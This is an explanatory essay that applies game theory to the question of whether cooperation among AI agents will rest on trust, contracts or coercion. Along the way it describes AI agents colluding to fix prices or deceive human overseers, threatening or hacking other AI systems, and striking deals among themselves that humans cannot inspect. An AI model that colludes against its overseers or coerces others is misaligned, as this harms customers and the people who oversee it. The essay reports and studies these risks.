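# Will cooperation among advanced AI systems rest on trust or on coercion?

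## What would it mean for AI cooperation to rest on trust or on coercion?

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that takes actions over many steps toward a goal. People and companies already use agents to buy services, exchange information and delegate work, so agents with different owners and goals increasingly have to deal with each other. Some expect that very capable agents will come to rely on each other, because agents that do so achieve more together and use fewer resources to protect themselves. Others expect that they will keep their agreements only where somebody watches them and punishes a breach. Neither prediction implies that the result would be good for people, because AI systems can cooperate well among themselves in ways that harm everyone else.

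Suppose a supermarket chain and a furniture retailer each use an AI agent to plan deliveries. Each agent has sales and traffic records that would improve the other's forecasts, and each has spare computing time when the other is busy. If they pool data and machines, both owners get better plans than either could make alone. But either agent could exploit the arrangement by taking its partner's records and sending back stale ones, or by filling the shared machines with its own jobs, and the partner might not notice for weeks.

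Running both agents on the same model would not remove the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of two instances of the model Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. They may turn out to be partners or fierce competitors. An agent unsure of a potential partner's intentions will, in the paper's words, "hedge and protect". For the delivery agents, this could mean checking every record that arrives, or keeping spare machines idle in case the partner withdraws. Such spending is a defensive cost because it goes into guarding against, deterring or surviving betrayal instead of into production.

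### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for this situation called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's decision. Suppose a delivery agent earns 1 unit working alone, and when it contributes to the pool, it gives up 1 unit and its partner gains 2. If both contribute, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If only one contributes, it ends with 1 − 1 = 0 and the other ends with 1 + 2 = 3. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers to test language models. The table gives the first agent's payoff first.

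| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner contributes, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner does not. Two agents that each maximize their own payoff therefore get 1 each, although both would prefer 2. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

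The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players need to know only their own payoffs for the argument for defecting to apply. Learning more about the partner does not change the conclusion, because an agent would still do better by defecting even if it knew its partner would contribute.

Some philosophers make an exception for players who think alike. Two exact copies in the same position will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, and cooperating looks better. Critics reply that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so each still does better by defecting. The dispute remains open, and it matters more in practice for AI than for people because AI agents may often meet others built on the same model, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

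### The stag hunt

Some joint projects offer no reward for cheating. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. The delivery agents would be in a stag hunt if the joint forecast worked only with honest data from both sides. An agent that held back would then get 1, the same as working alone, whether or not its partner contributed. Two contributors would still get 2 each, and a lone contributor would still get 0.

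Each agent does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so this game has two equilibria: both contribute, or both hold back. An agent that thinks its partner will contribute with probability *p* expects 2*p* from contributing and 1 from holding back, so it should contribute when *p* is above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses payoffs that require more confidence: 4 for a share of the stag, 3 for a hare and nothing for hunting the stag alone. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag only when more than 75% confident that the other will too. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so gives both possibilities equal odds, should hunt the hare. Some writers call these games of "assurance" or "trust".

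A well-founded belief that the partner will cooperate is enough to make cooperation the best choice in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Greater intelligence does not automatically produce that belief, because an agent that reasons without error will still hold back if it has good grounds to think that others will. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) build a wider argument on this point in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They describe cooperation as the process by which many actors, each adapting to the rest, select one equilibrium over another. Developers mostly train AI systems against a world that does not react to them, and Trivedi and colleagues argue that becoming more capable in this way does not ensure that the systems will reach a good equilibrium once they meet each other.

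### Trust, agreed enforcement and coercion

An agent trusts its partner when it risks a loss because it expects the partner not to betray it. Contributing first in a stag hunt is an example. Trust is different from cooperation, and Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object that game theorists often treat them as the same, which makes it impossible to ask whether one produces the other. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that trust spares people from working out every way an interaction might go, and measure trust by how much an agent reduces its monitoring of its partner. By this measure, a delivery agent that shares its data but audits every file it gets in return is cooperating without trusting. The measure requires only an agent's visible actions, which is convenient for studying language models because their internal states are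 hard to interpret.

Agreed enforcement consists of penalties or payments that the parties accept in advance, as in a contract. If both agents in the earlier prisoner's dilemma have signed a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 2, the defector keeps 3 − 2 = 1 and the victim ends with 0 + 2 = 2. Contributing then yields 2 and defecting yields 1 regardless of what the partner does, so neither agent needs to judge the other's character.

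Tewolde and colleagues study contracts of this sort together with three other mechanisms: repeated dealings with one partner, reputation, and a mediator to which agents can delegate their decisions. They prove that each of the four can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, though repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four. An agent that expects the other to refuse to sign a contract, for example, gains nothing by signing, so the two may fail to cooperate even when enforcement would remove the temptation to cheat.

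Researchers are now designing contracts for AI agents, and they differ on what should make the terms binding. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate the terms themselves and sign an agreement that all of them can see. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to supply a machine-checkable proof that a requested operation respects the agreed constraints before the system runs it, so the parties do not have to inspect or trust one another's agents. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes an economy in which agents vote on their own rules, while their owners post collateral and are responsible for what the agents do. All of these designs still require the parties to rely on something. The proofs, for instance, cover only the cases that the agent's model of its situation allows, so the parties depend on that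 model being right.

Coercion means getting cooperation by threatening a penalty that the threatened party did not agree to. The furniture retailer's agent might threaten to publish the supermarket's records unless it gets more computing time. Hammond and colleagues mention threats of this type, along with hacking another AI system to limit its resources. An authority could also coerce both agents by fining them for defecting, which is close to what the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought any lasting agreement needs. A fine of 2 for each defection lowers the defector's payoff from 3 to 1 if the other agent cooperates, and from 1 to −1 if the other agent defects. Cooperating yields 2 and 0 in those cases, so it becomes the better choice in both.

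The incentive resembles the one the contract created, but here the agent has not consented to the fine. That gives it more reason to look for ways around the fine, so the authority has to monitor it more closely. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists coercion among the failures of cooperation, meaning potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions between actors that use very advanced AI. Coerced agents may still do what the other side wants, so coercion is a possible foundation of cooperation, even if an inefficient one.

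These categories have no sharp borders. If the supermarket's agent announces that it will stop dealing with a cheat, it is threatening a penalty that the other agent never agreed to. Yet the prospect of losing a partner is also how repeated dealings ordinarily keep people honest, and few would call it coercion when the cheat loses only benefits that the partner was free to withhold. People would be more likely to call it coercion if one side controlled something the other could not do without. A cloud provider's agent that threatens to cut off a customer has far more power over that customer than one small supplier among hundreds would.

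Sharing information causes a similar problem, because delivery logs that improve a joint forecast also reveal whether each agent sent honest records. By sharing the logs, the two agents also submit to surveillance, the monitoring of agents to detect betrayal. Reputation raises the same issue on a larger scale, since Hammond and colleagues expect it to work for widely deployed agents only if someone monitors what those agents do. They also warn that whatever makes a promise credible can make a threat credible. For example, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore the files afterwards.

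### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Cooperation can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with betrayal. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone outside the group would want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one of the report's own experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers had trained one on the American rule of moving right and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had anything to gain from the failure, and a single message about which way to turn would have prevented it.

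In the report, conflict means any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example, because both agents could have received a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Another is a peaceful standoff in which two agents devote many resources to guarding against each other, if they could safely have devoted fewer. The stag hunt is a borderline case between conflict and miscoordination, because the hunters' interests differ but neither gains by letting the other down.

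Collusion is cooperation that succeeds at the expense of others, such as customers or overseers. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The report takes this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the desired outcome and greater capability may make matters worse. The choice between trust and coercion arises mainly in conflict, but any choice also affects collusion, because agents that have found an easy way to rely on each other can use it to fix prices or deceive their human overseers.

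### The two expectations and the evidence that would bear on them

One reason to expect trust is that, on the payoffs above, two agents that cooperate earn twice as much as two that defect. If they can cooperate without constant checking, they also save the resources that checking would use. Capable AI systems may also have ways of establishing trust that people lack. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust to represent them. According to the supplement, people would gain nothing from this because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one and would have no place in such deals.

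*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum post, compares AIs coordinating by reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. It considers this unfeasible for AIs without much better methods for interpreting what happens inside AI models.

The case for expecting coercion begins with the temptation to defect for a payoff of 3 instead of cooperating for 2. This temptation grows when the stakes are high. Hammond and colleagues add that AI agents may attract little trust by default because they can deceive, conceal what they do, and be easily created and deleted by whoever deploys them. These are serious reasons to doubt that cooperation will rest on trust, but some of them also count against coercion. An authority cannot easily fine a deleted agent unless it can reach the agent's owner. If agents are disposable, there might be little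 cooperation of either kind.

Trust and coercion can both produce cooperation, so observing cooperation doesn't show which one it rests on. Changing the conditions can reveal more. If agents cooperate out of fear, they should start to cheat when monitoring stops or the penalty shrinks, and they should keep up their safeguards even against partners with long clean records. If they trust each other, they should keep cooperating after monitoring stops and check a partner less as its clean record grows, even when the partner could still profit from betrayal. The prospect of future business complicates the test, because an unmonitored agent may behave well only to keep a customer. An experimenter can remove that motive by telling the agents which interaction is their last.

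Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, shows what part of such evidence could look like. In Chen's game, four agents must combine their answers to four puzzles into a password. An agent can spend a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. If it skips the check and submits a wrong password, it dies, and if nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth. To separate trust from general risk-taking, Chen compared each model with a version that kept no memory between games. When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. The two smaller models reduced theirs little or not at all.

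The agents in this game risked their survival on a teammate's record of good conduct, which is trust by the definition above. But everyone on the team wanted to escape, and the scripted teammate had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that some models rely on a partner that has proved competent. It does not test whether they would rely on a partner that would gain from betraying them, which is a harder case and the one on which the two expectations differ.

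Agreed enforcement makes a third outcome possible. Agents that are free to choose might trust each other in small matters but insist on a contract or a deposit when a betrayal would cause a large loss. It would then be useful to measure how large the potential loss must be before they ask for this protection, and what share of their gains they give up to get it.

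## How much can capable agents gain by trusting each other?

The delivery example assumed that cooperation would double both payoffs. To better estimate what capable agents gain from trust, we need to consider what they would do without it. Economists who study conflict start from a choice that any agent faces when no authority protects its property. It can use its resources to produce something, or to seize output and hold on to it. Jack Hirshleifer published an early form of the standard model in 1988, and *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) gives a version that can be solved in a few lines of algebra.

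### Production and arming

Two agents each have R units of resources. Each spends some amount x on arms and puts the rest into production. For software agents, arms could include intrusion tools, security checks and machines held in reserve. The output of both agents goes into one pot, and each agent's share depends on how its arms compare with its partner's. If the two spend x₁ and x₂, the first agent gets

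[x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ)] × (2R − x₁ − x₂).

The first bracket is an agent's share of the pot, and the second is the size of the pot. The number *m* measures how decisive force is. The agents do not have to fight, because they can divide the pot in the proportions expected from a fight.

One more unit of arms raises an agent's share but shrinks the pot by one unit. Suppose both agents spend the same amount x. The extra unit then raises the share by m/(4x) of a pot worth 2(R − x), a gain of m(R − x)/(2x). It costs the agent one half, since half of the missing output would have been its own. Neither agent wants to change its spending when the gain equals the cost, which gives m(R − x) = x, or

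x = mR/(1 + m).

Each agent ends with R/(1 + m). With R = 100 and m = 1, each spends 50 on arms and ends with 50. If neither armed, each would end with 100.

The waste persists because neither agent gains by cutting its arms alone. If one agent cut its arms to 40 while its partner stayed at 50, the pot would grow to 110, but the agent that cut would get only four ninths of it, or 48.9. Total disarmament would not last either, because an agent that spent a single unit on arms against an unarmed partner would take the entire pot of 199. If both promise to spend only 10, each can expect 90, but an agent that breaks the promise does best by spending about 35, which brings it about 121. The partner's best response to 35 is to spend about 49, and the best response to 49 is about 50, so both end up spending about 50 again.

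When force is more decisive, a lead in arms brings a larger share, so each agent has more reason to seek that lead. The table shows the effect for R = 100.

| Decisiveness *m* | Share won with twice the partner's arms | Each agent spends on arms | Each agent ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 67 | 33 |

Trust is therefore worth most where force is most decisive. At *m* = 0.5, two agents that could safely disarm would each have one and a half times as much as before, and at *m* = 2 they would have three times as much. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the higher *m* is, the less chance affects who wins. Nobody has estimated *m* for AI systems. It might be high if a single break-in gives an attacker control of everything its victim runs, and low if agents keep many independent copies and backups.

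An armed balance may not last when force is very decisive. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, finds that agents can live without an authority only if *m* is low enough and they earn enough to survive. Otherwise the arrangement collapses into disorder or gives way to a more organized one, such as a hierarchy. If each agent in the example needed 40 units to keep running, the balance at *m* = 2 would leave both with too little.

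Higher productivity alone does not make agents arm less. Suppose both become twice as good at turning resources into output. An extra unit of arms now wins twice as much, but it also displaces twice as much production, so each agent still puts half its resources into arms when m = 1. Each ends with 100, while two unarmed agents would have 200 each, so each agent's loss from mistrust has doubled from 50 to 100.

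### Where the model's case for trust weakens

The model may overstate the value of trust, partly because it gives even a small weapon extreme power against an undefended partner. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which shares depend on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of the ratio, so an unarmed agent keeps part of the pot. If an agent that put all 100 units into arms could take no more than 73% of the pot from an unarmed partner, neither agent would gain by arming, and both would keep 100 without having to trust each other. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, likewise finds that agents that meet only once can avoid conflict, although one may dominate the other. For AI agents, the value of trust would depend heavily on how well ordinary systems resist attack without special defences.

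The other feature is equality. Suppose instead that one agent has 160 units and its partner has 40, with m = 1. The poorer agent does best by putting all 40 into arms, and the richer one responds with about 49. The poorer agent ends with almost 50, more than the 40 it would produce in peace. It would accept a peace in which each side keeps its own output only if the richer agent also gave it about 10 units. The richer agent would still gain, since peace raises total output from 111 to 200. But it would be giving up those units to avoid an attack, so such a peace would rest partly on coercion.

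*The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) explains that poorer contenders often improve their position because they have good reason to put relatively more into the conflict. The richer side gains ground only when force is decisive enough. At m = 2, the agent with 40 units would end with about 30 if it fought, so it would prefer to keep its own output in peace.

### Projects that never start

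So far, the gain from trust has been what agents save on defense. Trust can also make new projects possible. Suppose the supermarket's and the furniture retailer's agents, each with 100 units, could build a forecasting system together. Each would have to put in 20 units and reveal its private sales records. The system would be worth 80 units to the pair, or nothing if either held back.

If the agents trust each other, each keeps 80 units for its usual business and receives half of the system's value, for a total of 80 + 40 = 120. In the armed standoff at m = 1, each had 50. Each agent therefore gains 70 units from trust, 50 from disarming and 20 from the project.

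Now suppose that the agents' other property is safe but that they expect to struggle over the finished system. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that when two equal rivals compete for a fixed prize at m = 1, each spends a quarter of its value on the contest. Each agent would then receive 40 on average but spend 20 on the project and 20 on the struggle, so neither would gain anything by starting. A project of this kind would be worthwhile above a value of 40 if the agents trusted each other, but only above 80 if they didn't. A very valuable project might still go ahead without trust, but the agents would gain less from it. If the system were worth 200, each would gain 30 instead of 80.

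Scientific research may offer many such projects. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect research to remain collaborative even if AI agents can each carry out every step of an investigation. One organization's agent may need tools, simulators or data that belong to another, and would need a way to pay for them. A dataset's owner has particular reason to be cautious, because it cannot take back what a partner has copied.

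### Evidence from human economies

Trusting societies tend to perform better economically. *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (Knack and Keefer, 1997) compared 29 market economies using data from the World Values Surveys, which ask people about their attitudes. Trust and norms of civic cooperation were associated with better economic performance, while membership in formal groups was not. *Trust and Growth* (Dincer and Uslaner, 2007) found a similar pattern among US states, which share a currency and a federal legal system. It estimated that a state with 10 percentage points more trust had 0.5 points more growth in income per head and 2.5 points more growth in employment over a decade.

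These correlations may have other explanations. Knack and Keefer also found more trust in countries with higher and more equal incomes, better education and institutions that restrain predatory rulers, all of which might help an economy directly. According to Bjørnskov's *Social Trust and Patterns of Growth* (2022), later studies confirmed the link and successfully addressed the problem of causation in several ways.

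The result may be hard to apply to AI agents. People who tell a survey that others can be trusted usually live among courts and police, and may be expressing confidence in those institutions as much as in their neighbours. Skaperdas (2003) observes that modern states have moved many contests from the battlefield into politics and the courts. The surveys therefore compare societies that have already escaped the worst of the arming problem, and may be weak evidence of how agents without such institutions would fare.

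In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill lamented how much human effort and talent goes into "merely neutralizing one another". Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, tried to measure this effort in a modern economy. They counted police, private guards, soldiers, court and prison staff, and people who make military equipment. They also counted supervisors, because part of a supervisor's job is to make sure that others work. They included prisoners and the unemployed because the prospect of prison or unemployment helps keep others in line.

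Bowles and Jayadev had to leave police and private guards out of their comparison of countries for lack of data. Even without them, guard labour ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in the United Kingdom and the United States. In a 2014 article quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, Bowles and Jayadev wrote that the American share had risen fivefold since 1890, when the homicide rate was much higher. In the arming model, agents spend a fifth of their resources on arms when *m* is 0.25, which suggests that force decides relatively little in these countries.

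That comparison is loose. The measure includes supervisors, many of whom also do productive work such as training people and solving technical problems. It omits the workers who make locks and security systems, because Bowles and Jayadev could not count them. They also point out that the Swiss may rely more on neighbours to keep order, which the measure leaves out too.

Among the countries with data, guard labour was strongly correlated with income inequality (0.91). This fits the example of the agents with 160 and 40 units, in which the poorer agent had a strong reason to arm. But Bowles and Jayadev caution that none of their correlations establishes a cause.

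### Which costs could AI agents avoid?

Before two agents can gain anything from each other, they have to find each other and agree on terms. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, predicts that agents will greatly reduce these transaction costs because they can search, negotiate and close deals for their users.

Tomašev and colleagues describe several systems that would help agents work together. AgentDNS is a directory through which agents could find tools and other agents across organizations. COALESCE lets an agent split up a task and hire specialists for the parts they can do at lower cost. Tomašev and colleagues compare how fast negotiation could become to high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. They warn that more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals, so the gains may be very unequal.

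Agents that trust each other can probably also save time by sharing knowledge. A person may need months to teach a colleague a skill, while an AI system can send a partner a dataset, a program or a trained model almost at once and keep the original. Tomašev and colleagues give a modest example in which an agent sells a robot a summary of where other robots are, so that the robot can judge whether a job offer is fair. Easy copying makes pooling knowledge more valuable, since both agents can use what either one knows, but it also makes theft more profitable, since a stolen copy works as well as a purchased one.

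None of these savings removes the temptation to betray. Faster search and negotiation make more deals possible, including deals with strangers who have no track record. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to face websites and messages designed to trick them into unauthorized spending or revealing secrets. An agent that negotiates more often also has more chances to reveal its user's preferences and plans. Agents may therefore use some of what they save on finding partners to guard against them.

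More efficient arms would save nothing in the production model. If each unit of spending gave both agents twice as much protection and attacking power, the ratio between their arms would stay the same, and at m = 1 each would still spend 50. More efficient checking could save resources, because an agent that verifies a partner's records does not force the partner to do more checking in return. If AI agents could check each other's work with very little effort, they could get much of the gain from cooperation without trusting each other.

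There is a precedent in American trucking, where companies no longer needed drivers whose own interests made them careful once monitoring became cheap. Drivers who owned their trucks paid for their own fuel and repairs, so they had reason to drive economically. This gave them an advantage on routes where drivers' and companies' interests diverged most. During the 1980s, as Bowles and Jayadev recount, companies installed recorders that showed how fast their drivers drove and how long they stood idle. Company drivers then slowed down, and company fleets took business from the owner-drivers.

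### Why a large gain does not make trust rational

A large joint gain gives each agent a reason to want cooperation but no reason to expect it from the other. In the earlier example of the forecasting system worth 80, the retailer's agent might perform the last step and so hold the finished product. If it shares the system, it ends with 120. If it keeps the system, it ends with 160, its remaining 80 plus the system's 80, and the supermarket's agent is left with 80. An agent that cares only about its own payoff and expects no further dealings will keep the system. A partner that foresees this will not take part, and both will end with the 100 they started with.

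Making the project more valuable increases the gain from betrayal but reduces the confidence needed to take part. Suppose the system is worth 200. Honest sharing now gives each agent 180, but the retailer's agent could have 280 by keeping everything, so its gain from betrayal has risen from 40 to 100. The supermarket's agent still risks 20 units, but for a larger reward, so it should join if it thinks the chance of honest sharing is above 20%, compared with 50% for the smaller system.

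Whether larger projects are easier or harder to start therefore depends on how the partner responds to temptation. A bigger gain makes trust more reasonable if the partner's honesty does not vary with the stakes. But if it is honest only when it has little to gain from cheating, its clean record in small deals is poor evidence about how it will act in a large one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas similarly conclude from their models that the prospect of mutual gain is not enough to produce a better outcome. They add that trade in a contested resource can lead rivals to arm more, and that the resources spent on these extra arms can outweigh the gains from the trade.

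Agents can use a large gain to pay for safeguards. The smaller system yields a surplus of 40 for the pair, so both would benefit from paying a neutral service 10 to hold the finished product until each had a copy. For the larger system, they could afford up to 160. If a project had a surplus of only 5, a service costing 10 would be too expensive, and the project would go ahead only if the agents trusted each other.

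## When does the prospect of future dealings make betrayal unprofitable?

The retailer's agent kept the finished forecasting system because it expected no further dealings with its partner, the supermarket's agent. If the two will meet again, keeping the system could lose it future business, because the supermarket's agent can refuse to work with it. Such a refusal is an example of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. The theory of repeated games shows how much future business is needed for direct reciprocity to deter betrayal.

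### The threshold for permanent retaliation

Suppose the two delivery agents repeat their prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability δ, called the continuation probability, that they play another. Each agent contributes until the other defects, then defects in every later round.

An agent that keeps contributing gets 2 in every round, so it can expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it gets 3 at once and 1 in each later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good when

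2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

For other payoffs, let T be what a lone defector gets, R what each gets from mutual cooperation and P what each gets from mutual defection. The condition is then

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With δ at 1/2, the relationship lasts two rounds on average, so the delivery agents need little future business. They would need more if the temptation were stronger. For example, if a lone defector got 11 instead of 3, δ would have to be 0.9, which means ten rounds on average.

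The threat of permanent defection is credible because an agent that expects its partner to defect forever does best by defecting too. But both agents would earn more if they resumed cooperating, and an agent that expects this to happen quickly has less to lose by betraying its partner.

The argument also requires that the agents' dealings have no known end. If both agents know that round 100 is the last, they will defect in it because no retaliation can follow. Their conduct in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so they will defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this holds even if the agents know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, though each must be sure that the other reasons in the same way. A known shutdown date could therefore undermine cooperation long before it arrives. But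 if each agent thinks there is even a small chance that the other simply reciprocates, both may cooperate until close to the end.

### How soon and how widely a betrayal becomes known

The condition above applies when the partner notices a betrayal at once. If the partner notices only after *k* rounds, the cheater collects 3 in each of those rounds before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

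| Rounds before the partner notices | δ needed | Average length of such a relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 3 | 0.79 | 5 rounds |
| 10 | 0.93 | 15 rounds |
| 30 | 0.98 | 44 rounds |

Since δᵏ is the probability that the relationship is still going *k* rounds later, the relationship must have at least an even chance of lasting until the cheating is discovered. Dealing more often does not help by itself. If two AI agents trade a thousand times a day instead of once, but an audit still takes a week, a cheat can be dishonest in a thousand times as many rounds before anyone finds out.

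Speed may matter more for the choice of partner. The AI safety textbook chapter *Cooperation* warns that advanced AI systems may prefer to cooperate with each other rather than with people, who can take much longer to return a favour.

Agents that change partners every round cannot retaliate themselves, so they depend on reputation, which is information about past conduct that reaches agents who did not witness it. Suppose δ is 0.8 and a betrayal becomes known to everyone with probability *q*, after which all later partners defect against the cheat. The cheat gains 1 now by betraying. If exposed, it loses 1 in each later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ) = 4. Its expected loss is therefore 4*q*, which is at least as large as the gain when *q* is 1/4 or more.

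Better information can therefore partly make up for less future business, and vice versa. At δ = 0.5 exposure would have to be certain, while at δ = 0.95 a chance of about 1 in 19 would be enough. Experiments that vary both can test whether language models respond this way.

### Why many outcomes can last

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since universal defection remains an equilibrium however high δ is. The folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game allows can be an equilibrium outcome, provided each player gets more than the others can hold it down to. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a strong version in which players also have good reason to punish deviations.

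Repeated dealings can sustain quite unequal bargains. In the delivery game, each agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 per round by defecting. Suppose the supermarket's agent contributes in every round, but the retailer's agent contributes in only three rounds out of four. The supermarket's agent then averages 1.5 per round and the retailer's agent averages 2.25. If any departure from this pattern brings permanent defection, a patient supermarket's agent will accept it, since 1.5 is more than 1.

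Doubts about the partner do not narrow the range of possible outcomes much. Fudenberg and Maskin also studied long games with a known end, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational. They showed that these games can support the same set of outcomes as an endless game, with the outcome depending on the kind of irrationality each player suspects.

Repetition makes it easier for trust to start. Suppose an agent at δ = 0.8 can either always defect or follow the rule of permanent retaliation, and does not know which its partner will do. The table gives its expected total payoff.

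| | Partner retaliates permanently | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent retaliates permanently** | 10 | 4 |
| **Agent always defects** | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt. The agent should start by contributing if it thinks the chance of meeting a reciprocator is at least 25%, or at least 11% at δ = 0.9. With enough future dealings, unlike in a single round, a fairly weak belief that the partner will reciprocate justifies contributing, because the agent risks only one bad round to find out.

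### Tit for tat and the effect of errors

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments to find out which rules do well. Each submitted program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against all the others. The winner was tit for tat, which contributes in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It also won a second tournament, with 63 programs, although the entrants knew how it had won the first. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also give a threshold of 1/2, and he set the chance of another round at 0.997, so future rounds counted heavily.

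Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Tit for tat had an advantage because many other entries resembled it or worked well with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. The leading programs cooperated with each other but seemed to exploit weaker ones.

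*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. An agent's best strategy therefore depends on which opponents it expects to meet.

Tit for tat also performs badly when there are errors. Suppose two agents use it and one defects by accident, perhaps because a file arrived damaged. The other defects in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep alternating until another error interrupts the pattern. If errors are rare but never stop, each agent averages 1.5 per round in the long run instead of 2. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random in Axelrod's field, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat no longer won.

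A partial remedy is generous tit for tat, in which an agent overlooks some defections at random. If both delivery agents overlook 20% of defections, an accident leads to four more on average instead of an endless series. But if an agent overlooks too many, its partner does better by cheating. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it later only through the partner's response. If the partner overlooks a share *g* of defections, contributing raises the agent's payoff in the next round by 2(1 − *g*) on average, so it is worthwhile when 2δ(1 − *g*) ≥ 1. With *g* at 20%, δ must be at least 0.625 instead of 0.5. At δ = 0.8, an agent can overlook up to 37.5% of defections before cheating becomes profitable for its partner.

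Another forgiving rule is win-stay, lose-shift, under which an agent contributes if both agents made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accident, two such agents both defect once and then return to cooperation. With the delivery payoffs, however, one round of punishment is not quite enough to deter deliberate cheating, because the cheat gains 1 immediately and loses 1 a round later, when the loss counts for less.

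Populations of agents may never settle on one strategy. The forum post *The Pavlov Strategy* describes a cycle in which forgiving strategies displace tit for tat, defectors exploit the forgiving ones, and tit for tat returns because it does well among defectors.

### Extortion

An agent can also use retaliation to take more than an equal share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered rules that let one player fix the relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. Under one such rule for the delivery agents' payoffs, the extorting agent defects whenever its partner has just defected, and contributes with probability 5/7 when its partner has just contributed.

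The partner gives up 1 by contributing and gets back 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, in the next round. A patient partner therefore gains by contributing every time, which gives it an average of 1.43 per round and the extorting agent 2.29. Mutual defection would give each of them 1, so the extorting agent's gain over that amount is three times its partner's. This ratio stays the same whatever the partner does, so the partner can reduce the extorting agent's gain only by reducing its own.

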